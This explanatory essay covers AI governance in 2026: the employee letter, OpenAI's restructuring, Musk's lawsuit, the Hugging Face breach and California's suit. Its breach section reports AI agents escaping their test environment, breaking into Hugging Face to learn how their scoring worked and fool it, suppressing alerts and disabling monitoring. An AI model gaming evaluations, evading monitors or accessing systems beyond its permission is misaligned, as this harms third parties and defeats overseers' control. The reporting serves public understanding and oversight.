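The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then had his own company. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

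This support shows how little the letter threatened the companies, which could endorse it without changing any of their plans. The Maven petitioners wanted their own employer to give up a contract, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the government to help all the companies at once. The signatories had good reason to ask the government. A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, so the staff of one company cannot solve the problem by petitioning their own managers.

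What happened next is hard to attribute to the letter, because Altman and Amodei both had their own reasons to act after a summer of security failures. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported, and he later said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised to match this. The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on advanced AI and open a channel for incidents, but days later President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

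### Whether automation weakens employees

A threat to quit gives staff leverage only while the company needs them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seeking power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI systems could remove this restraint by doing the work instead. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already reducing headcounts and making internal resistance harder.

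The companies' figures give this argument some support. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it estimated Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

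But the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how easily a company could replace its engineers. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the result and fix what the model gets wrong. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads, and people still supervise that work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", but people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. The companies also benefit commercially from showing that their products can replace skilled labour.

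The timing also weakens the argument, because Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in April 2024, when AI wrote a much smaller share of its code. Its parent company's workforce grew from about 85,000 people in early 2018 to about 190,000 at the end of 2025. About a thousand employees, or one in 200, signed the 2026 letter on military use, compared with one in 20 for Maven. Lower participation, restrictions on internal discussion and contracts that are hard to leave explain Google's resistance at least as well as automation does.

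Automation may also concentrate bargaining power in fewer employees before eliminating it. If 20 engineers with AI agents can do the work of 100, the other 80 lose most of their leverage, but losing any one of the 20 would reduce the company's output by about five times as much as before. Those who remain would probably be senior employees with large shareholdings, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that such employees may side with the chief executive.

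Whistleblowing depends less on employees being hard to replace, since even someone whose job is about to disappear can report what they have seen. But if AI agents take over much of a company's safety testing, fewer people will know what the tests found, and fewer will be in the jobs that SB 53 protects.

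## OpenAI's restructuring: two attorneys general and Elon Musk's lawsuit

The staff revolt of November 2023 forced out most of OpenAI's board, but the new directors had the same legal duties. OpenAI was still a charity that controlled a business, and state attorneys general, who supervise charities, could take its directors to court. When OpenAI tried a year later to end the charity's control, two attorneys general got it to change the plan. Elon Musk, who had helped to found and fund the charity, asked a federal court to undo the commercial structure. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

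### Why the states had a say

A charitable nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, whereas an ordinary company's directors can change its line of business whenever they think something else will be more profitable. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

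Such a broad purpose is hard to enforce. A child can sue a trustee who wastes money meant for that child, but courts do not give everyone on earth standing (the legal right to bring a claim) over one charity's decisions. US states therefore rely mainly on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also has authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI cites a state law that makes the office primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets.

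The two states therefore had a power over OpenAI that they lack over Meta or Google. They could object to a corporate reorganisation on the ground that it would not serve OpenAI's mission, without proving that ChatGPT had harmed anyone or that OpenAI had broken a safety rule.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a subsidiary to raise money. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) explains that investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This company would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on projects in health care,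 education and science.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October after news of the plan emerged. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, published an open letter in April 2025 urging both officials to stop the plan.

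The coalition mainly objected that the charity would give up control of the technology it existed to control. Money for schools and hospitals would be a poor substitute, since a charity that owned some shares could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. The states would also lose most of their power over the business, because they supervised it through the nonprofit. If the new company ignored its stated purpose, only its shareholders could sue, and they would gain the most from higher profits.

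OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI said at the time that it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices. The two accounts agree, which is good evidence that the states changed the plan, but they do not show how much the coalition's letter added.

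OpenAI may also have had its own reason to let the nonprofit choose directors. In February 2025, after Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover. The power to choose directors protects the existing leadership from outside buyers as well as the mission from shareholders.

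The coalition still objected to the revised plan, and the states negotiated over it for five more months. In September the attorneys general told the board that recent deaths linked to ChatGPT were unacceptable, and that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* describes the pressure from OpenAI, which had told Bonta that many potential investors stayed away because of its nonprofit structure. Its executives had also reportedly discussed leaving California. Altman later said he had assured Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The first commitment in the final memorandum is to keep both headquarters in California.

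### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office signed its memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" on similar terms the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the first plan and the earlier structure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
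|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Choice of directors and approval of safety decisions |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| State oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
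| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The foundation's control depends on its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, but so can other shareholders, who can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote. The company needs the foundation's written consent to change the mission, create more Class N shares or sell most of the business. However, the foundation could choose to give up its Class N shares.

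A two-thirds vote was hard to reach at the time of the deal because the foundation owned 26 per cent of the shares. If every share voted, its opponents would have needed about 90 per cent of the rest. That percentage falls as the company sells new shares. If the foundation's stake shrank to 15 per cent, its opponents would need about 78 per cent of the rest.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For other decisions, such as pricing or lobbying, they can weigh the mission against profit. The rule could matter a great deal if a model is profitable but risky. The definition of a safety issue also matters, because directors can consider shareholders' interests when they classify a decision as commercial.

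The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest specific power in the agreement. It can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives its papers. An unpublished board resolution from September 2024 sets out more of the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far it extends.

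The remaining terms mostly give the states information:

- Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff at least every quarter.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move out of the state.

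### The lost profit caps

The deal removed the caps on investors' profits. Whether this cost the foundation money depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the business eventually produces a total value V for its owners, and that the old caps would have let investors and employees keep at most C. Once V exceeded C, the nonprofit would have received V − C. It now owns 26 per cent, or 0.26V, so the old arrangement would have paid it more when

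V − C > 0.26V, which means V > 1.35C.

This leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier stake and its new warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not published the value of C or the size of the warrant, so outsiders cannot calculate where the foundation would break even. In general, the foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI does moderately well, and worse off if it makes the enormous profits the caps were designed for. Obsolete points out that investors would have had little reason to fight the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them.

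Not For Private Gain raises a different problem with the warrant. Because the warrant pays out only if the company grows very quickly, it could give the foundation a reason to favour speed when its safety committee ought to be cautious.

### Who can enforce the agreement

California has the clearest way to enforce OpenAI's commitments. Under its memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta could therefore ask a judge to enforce a specific promise, such as the quarterly meetings, without proving that the directors had breached their duties to the charity. Jennings made similar commitments a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, and has said that her office is "not shy" about going to court.

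Both attorneys general also keep their older power over the foundation's directors, who owe their duties to the mission and the public. If the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue. The case would be difficult because a judge would have to assess the committee's reasons, and the directors could say they had honestly misjudged the risk.

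The company's legal charter contains the rule on safety decisions, so its shareholders, including the foundation, may be able to enforce that rule under corporate law. OpenAI also promised in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is careful about safety and close to building AGI. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will follow. But the promise is not in the company's legal charter, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

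The 21-day rule gives California's attorney general advance notice of a transaction, but the attorney general would still have to go to court to stop it. Three weeks is a short time to review the sale of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense and demand more information, and the notice does not count as filed until it is complete.

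Users, employees and coalition members cannot enforce any of these terms themselves. They can send evidence to an attorney general, who may choose not to act on it. The coalition's campaign shows that this can work when officials are already interested, but the campaigners had no right to a hearing and no part in the negotiations.

No judge has decided whether the restructuring was lawful. Obsolete argues that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would serve its mission better than the existing structure, and that two elected officials made a political decision to allow it. This criticism is serious because California's memorandum lists OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue among its reasons. But a lawsuit could have taken years, and the states might have lost. The agreement immediately gave them a safety committee with a veto and regular information.

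### The first year

When the restructuring closed, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit "remains in control" and now had a direct path to major resources. The foundation promised $25 billion for work on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. At the Musk trial in 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, described OpenAI as a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization".

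Critics point to the overlap between the two boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the deal's first year, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. As foundation directors, these nine are supposed to oversee decisions they made as company directors. They have a duty to put the mission first when acting for the foundation, but can weigh it against profit when acting for the company. The memorandum's safeguard is annual training on the difference between the two roles. The banking executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, serve on both boards.

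The two who serve only on the foundation's board are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and later advised the US government. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses his appointment as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over the break-in at Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the deadline or the uproar hastened it. But the appointment met one of the five tests that Not For Private Gain had set for the first year, by adding a new independent director with relevant expertise.

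The two states had worded this condition differently. Delaware wanted at least two directors, including Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter must do so. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, so on a literal reading he meets Delaware's condition but not California's. Both versions have the same purpose, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum.

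It is harder to find out what the safety committee has done. The agreement lets the committee stop a release but does not require it to publish its decisions. Shortly after the deal, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped their test environments, but that does not show that the committee ordered the pause.

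A committee can also influence a company without issuing a veto. As with Pettit's editor, developers might fix whatever they expect the committee to reject before it reviews their work. Records of what the committee asked for and how the company responded would help to show whether this happens. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require such records for important releases.

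The committee also needs resources, since part-time directors cannot test frontier models by themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such term. It does require the company to give the foundation reasonable access to the company's staff, research and models without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, so the foundation could demand a good deal of help if its directors wanted it.

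The *OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety-focused teams in roughly two years, which could leave the committee with fewer specialists to consult. Its complaint that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is less convincing, because the change was to the mission statement in a tax filing, while the memorandum defines the mission as the one stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

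### What Musk claimed

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a federal one on 5 August. His two main claims at trial were that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning his donations into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

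Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also sought about $150 billion, which he said should go to charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A victory would still have helped him because he owned a competitor, xAI.

Donors usually cannot sue over what a charity does with their gifts. Musk argued that the law made an exception for a donor whom the charity had asked for money, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, but Obsolete notes that she thought she had the power to block it if Musk had standing. The states' agreement did not prevent her from blocking it, since the California memorandum says that it does not affect other litigation.

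The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it with Tesla.

### Why the court did not decide who was right

The law gave Musk three years to sue on the charitable trust claim, so he had to show that it arose after August 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2022 for the second claim and November 2021 for the third.

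Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary was public knowledge in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide this question of timing before trial because it depended on disputed facts, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

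On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both main claims had been filed too late. Following the instructions on the verdict form, they stopped there and did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The jury was only advisory because a judge decides claims of this kind, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its findings at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion.

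Lawyers for both sides overstated their positions after the verdict. Musk's lawyer, Molo, called the defence technical, although the jury had rejected Musk's account of when he could have sued. OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", but the jurors had made no finding on most of them.

The time limit makes it hard to challenge a gradual change. A donor who sued in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in control and that the caps protected the public. By the time the caps were gone, the time limit had been running for years. Musk was an unsympathetic example because he had known about the plans for a for-profit company and had wanted to run one himself. But a donor with no inside knowledge would have found it even harder to decide when to sue.

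Murray and Andhov see the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. California's attorney general has more time to sue, generally ten years in cases over charitable assets. Bonta promised not to object to the 2025 restructuring, but only if the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said on the day he lost that he would appeal. He could not do so immediately because the judge had set aside other parts of the case for later, and parties must normally wait for a final judgment on the whole case. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate judgment on the claims he had lost. By the time of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary available in October, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio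 de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

An appeal would face the same timing problem. A law professor told Bloomberg Law that the higher court would review the judge's decision and that the jury's verdict technically has "no standing" there (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). But appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. If Musk won, he would probably get a new trial on whether OpenAI had breached its trust, without any immediate change to the company's structure.

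The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say OpenAI and Microsoft hurt rivals by discouraging investors from backing them and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Mondaq reports that Gonzalez Rogers doubts these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk's companies also have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, with a trial due to start on 15 March 2027. A ruling on either set of claims would not decide whether OpenAI has followed its charitable mission.

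### What the trial made public

Musk's lawyers used discovery to get material that OpenAI had never published. Jurors saw a private journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. In one entry he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Jurors also heard hours of testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023.

According to a court filing, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists several examples from the litigation. Altman owned about $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Such holdings are a reason to ask who approved the contract and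 whether those people had a stake in it, but they do not prove that anyone made a bad decision for OpenAI.

A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The evidence is also relevant to the 2025 agreement, under which California requires most of the company's directors to be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgement, but lets the board decide who qualifies. OpenAI has counted D'Angelo as independent, along with Taylor, who runs Sierra, a company that does business with OpenAI. Bonta's office can now use sworn evidence to question those decisions at its quarterly meetings.

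## The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and a year later he sued the company over how it tests its models. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intrusion first, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

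### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products for the test, because they would have hidden the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents out of other people's systems. The agents reached the internet anyway, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and got into Hugging Face's internal systems.

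Most of the early dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
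| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, makes repairs and resumes testing | The leaders of incident response do not grasp the importance of the agents' messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public learns of the attack but not its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still does not know |
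| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the stolen credentials, and it discloses its role | The public learns the source |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside researchers publish reports | The public gets a detailed account of July |
| September | Bonta announces an investigation and, around the end of the month, serves a subpoena | The state asks about other incidents |
| 16 November | Bonta sues | The public learns that OpenAI has allegedly reported more than 80 losses of control |

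OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI's own chronology includes both. In June, OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test, and staff let the test continue. In early July, its leaders missed the importance of the messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

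A few outsiders knew parts of this early. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software the agents had taken over, about a flaw in it, and Hugging Face found the break-in to its own systems. The public knew nothing until Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. OpenAI might have found the break-in through its own alert three days later and disclosed it anyway. But Hugging Face had its own records and could publish them without OpenAI's permission, so it was much better placed to expose the break-in than a regulator or a user would have been.

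### An outside review on OpenAI's terms

After the breach, OpenAI let in three outside researchers: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days on site in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working from about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

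The researchers' work changed the public account of the breach. OpenAI wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. The researchers concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. The researchers also got better data by raising questions about the transcripts and noting gaps in them, after which OpenAI invited them back twice.

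But OpenAI set the limits of the review. It chose the dates the researchers would study, which excluded the training incidents in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers did not examine how the company handled the breach or check its report. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information other than the general terms of the review, although the researchers said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

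The researchers also knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they acknowledged that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their findings, but investigators who depend on companies for future invitations have a reason to be tactful.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents and did not respond when she asked about them. A commenter on the forum version of the researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter suggested that, if companies refused, legislators should consider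 requiring this access after serious incidents.

METR has since said that a full investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's invitation covered only part of this.

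### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

State officials began by asking for information. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said OpenAI had "released" the model, but the company said it was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The mistake matters because whether a model is on sale or still in testing affects which laws apply.

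Bonta used his subpoena power to demand information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks well beyond the Hugging Face case, according to the California Attorney General's office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI supplied only a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties in response.

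OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the July attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings without handing over the documents an investigator wants.

The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to find out what happened. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account and that a judge could also order better monitoring and other safeguards. Myrow adds that the public may see much less if the parties settle before trial.

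### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It relies on two general state laws, not on the 2025 memorandum that gave Bonta regular meetings with the company.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, it does not require the attorney general to show that a competitor was harmed or that anyone lost money. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also objects to the testing itself, because agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. "Unlawful" practices can include breaches of other statutes, so the alleged breach of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, can also support this claim.

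Hacking is also a federal crime, but prosecutors normally have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says nobody did. California's civil claims avoid that problem. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description is harder to defend if the company did lose control of its agents dozens of times, though the other incidents may have been much less serious.

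A public nuisance is a condition that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as fumes from a factory. US officials have also sued makers of lead paint and opioids for public nuisance, with mixed results. Those manufacturers could argue that the harm happened after they had sold the product and no longer controlled it. OpenAI can't easily argue this because the agents were running in its own research environment, which makes its case more like the factory's.

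The nuisance claim is also difficult because the court has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct, and the result may depend on how the court describes that conduct. California asks about the value of unsafe testing, which is presumably low. OpenAI can point to the value of testing in general, since a company that never measures a model's hacking ability won't know which safeguards the model needs. I expect much of the argument to be about containment, because both sides can accept that some testing of this kind is useful.

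The normal remedy for a nuisance is also to end it, and OpenAI can say it has shut down the model and rebuilt its defences. But another agent got past an internet restriction during training on 20 September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

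### More than 80 incidents

The suit's best-known allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, puts the number it had disclosed at 27.

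If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases. But they may count different kinds of event. A company could reasonably count an agent that opened a forbidden web page as a loss of control, so the figure of 80 does not mean that 80 organisations suffered an attack. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which blurs this distinction. Without dates, targets and consequences for each case, outsiders can't tell whether he has found a pattern of serious attacks or one serious attack and many minor faults. The state says OpenAI refused to provide those details.

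OpenAI replies that it has been transparent. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Pusateri pointed to the two August reports, the company's notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. This reply has some merit, because much of the state's case draws on things OpenAI chose to publish, and a company watching the lawsuit could conclude that publishing less is safer. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by staying quiet.

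Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. But Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development. Bonta is asking for much less, from one company, and does not have to prove an injury of his own.

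Other companies have similar problems. That is not a defense to either legal claim, but it affects what a victory would achieve, because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. They might change their practices to avoid the next lawsuit, or they might just welcome OpenAI having to move more slowly.

### What the state could win

California wants civil penalties, an injunction, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR describes the financial demand as damages, but the suit is not a way for Hugging Face to recover its losses. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations against both named defendants, the total would be

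80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

OpenAI would hardly notice this. It is about what the outside researchers used in free computing credits during their review.

The total depends on what counts as a violation, which the law does not define. Counting each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation would give $3.5 million. Counting each person reached by a misleading statement could give far more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. One million violations at the full rate would cost the two OpenAI defendants $5 billion between them, though a judge could set a lower amount for each violation.

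Unless the court counts in that way, the injunction matters more than the money, but it would also be harder to write. An order to test models safely would be too vague to enforce, while a detailed list of technical controls could be out of date within months. Idaho's disability case showed how long a court can spend supervising a remedy even when both sides have agreed on it.

OpenAI has made the judge's task somewhat easier by publishing its own plan, which includes isolating test systems, attacking them regularly to find weaknesses, monitoring the models' reasoning and centralising incident response. The court could make those promises binding and appoint someone to check that OpenAI keeps them. OpenAI could hardly call its own measures impractical, although it might reasonably want freedom to replace them with better ones.

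None of this will happen quickly unless the state obtains a preliminary injunction or the parties settle. IBTimes UK reported soon after the filing that no court had ruled on either claim. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter at the end of that week, and The News International's account, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, mentions no hearing or ruling.

### Washington and Canberra

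The Federal Trade Commission can investigate the whole industry, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. It can demand documents and written answers, and ask a federal court to enforce those demands. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices and seek an order like the one it obtained against Facebook in 2019. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices, and Myrow notes that its investigations can take years.

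An FTC official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026). Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If Axios is right, the breach did not start the investigation, though it may have made it more urgent.

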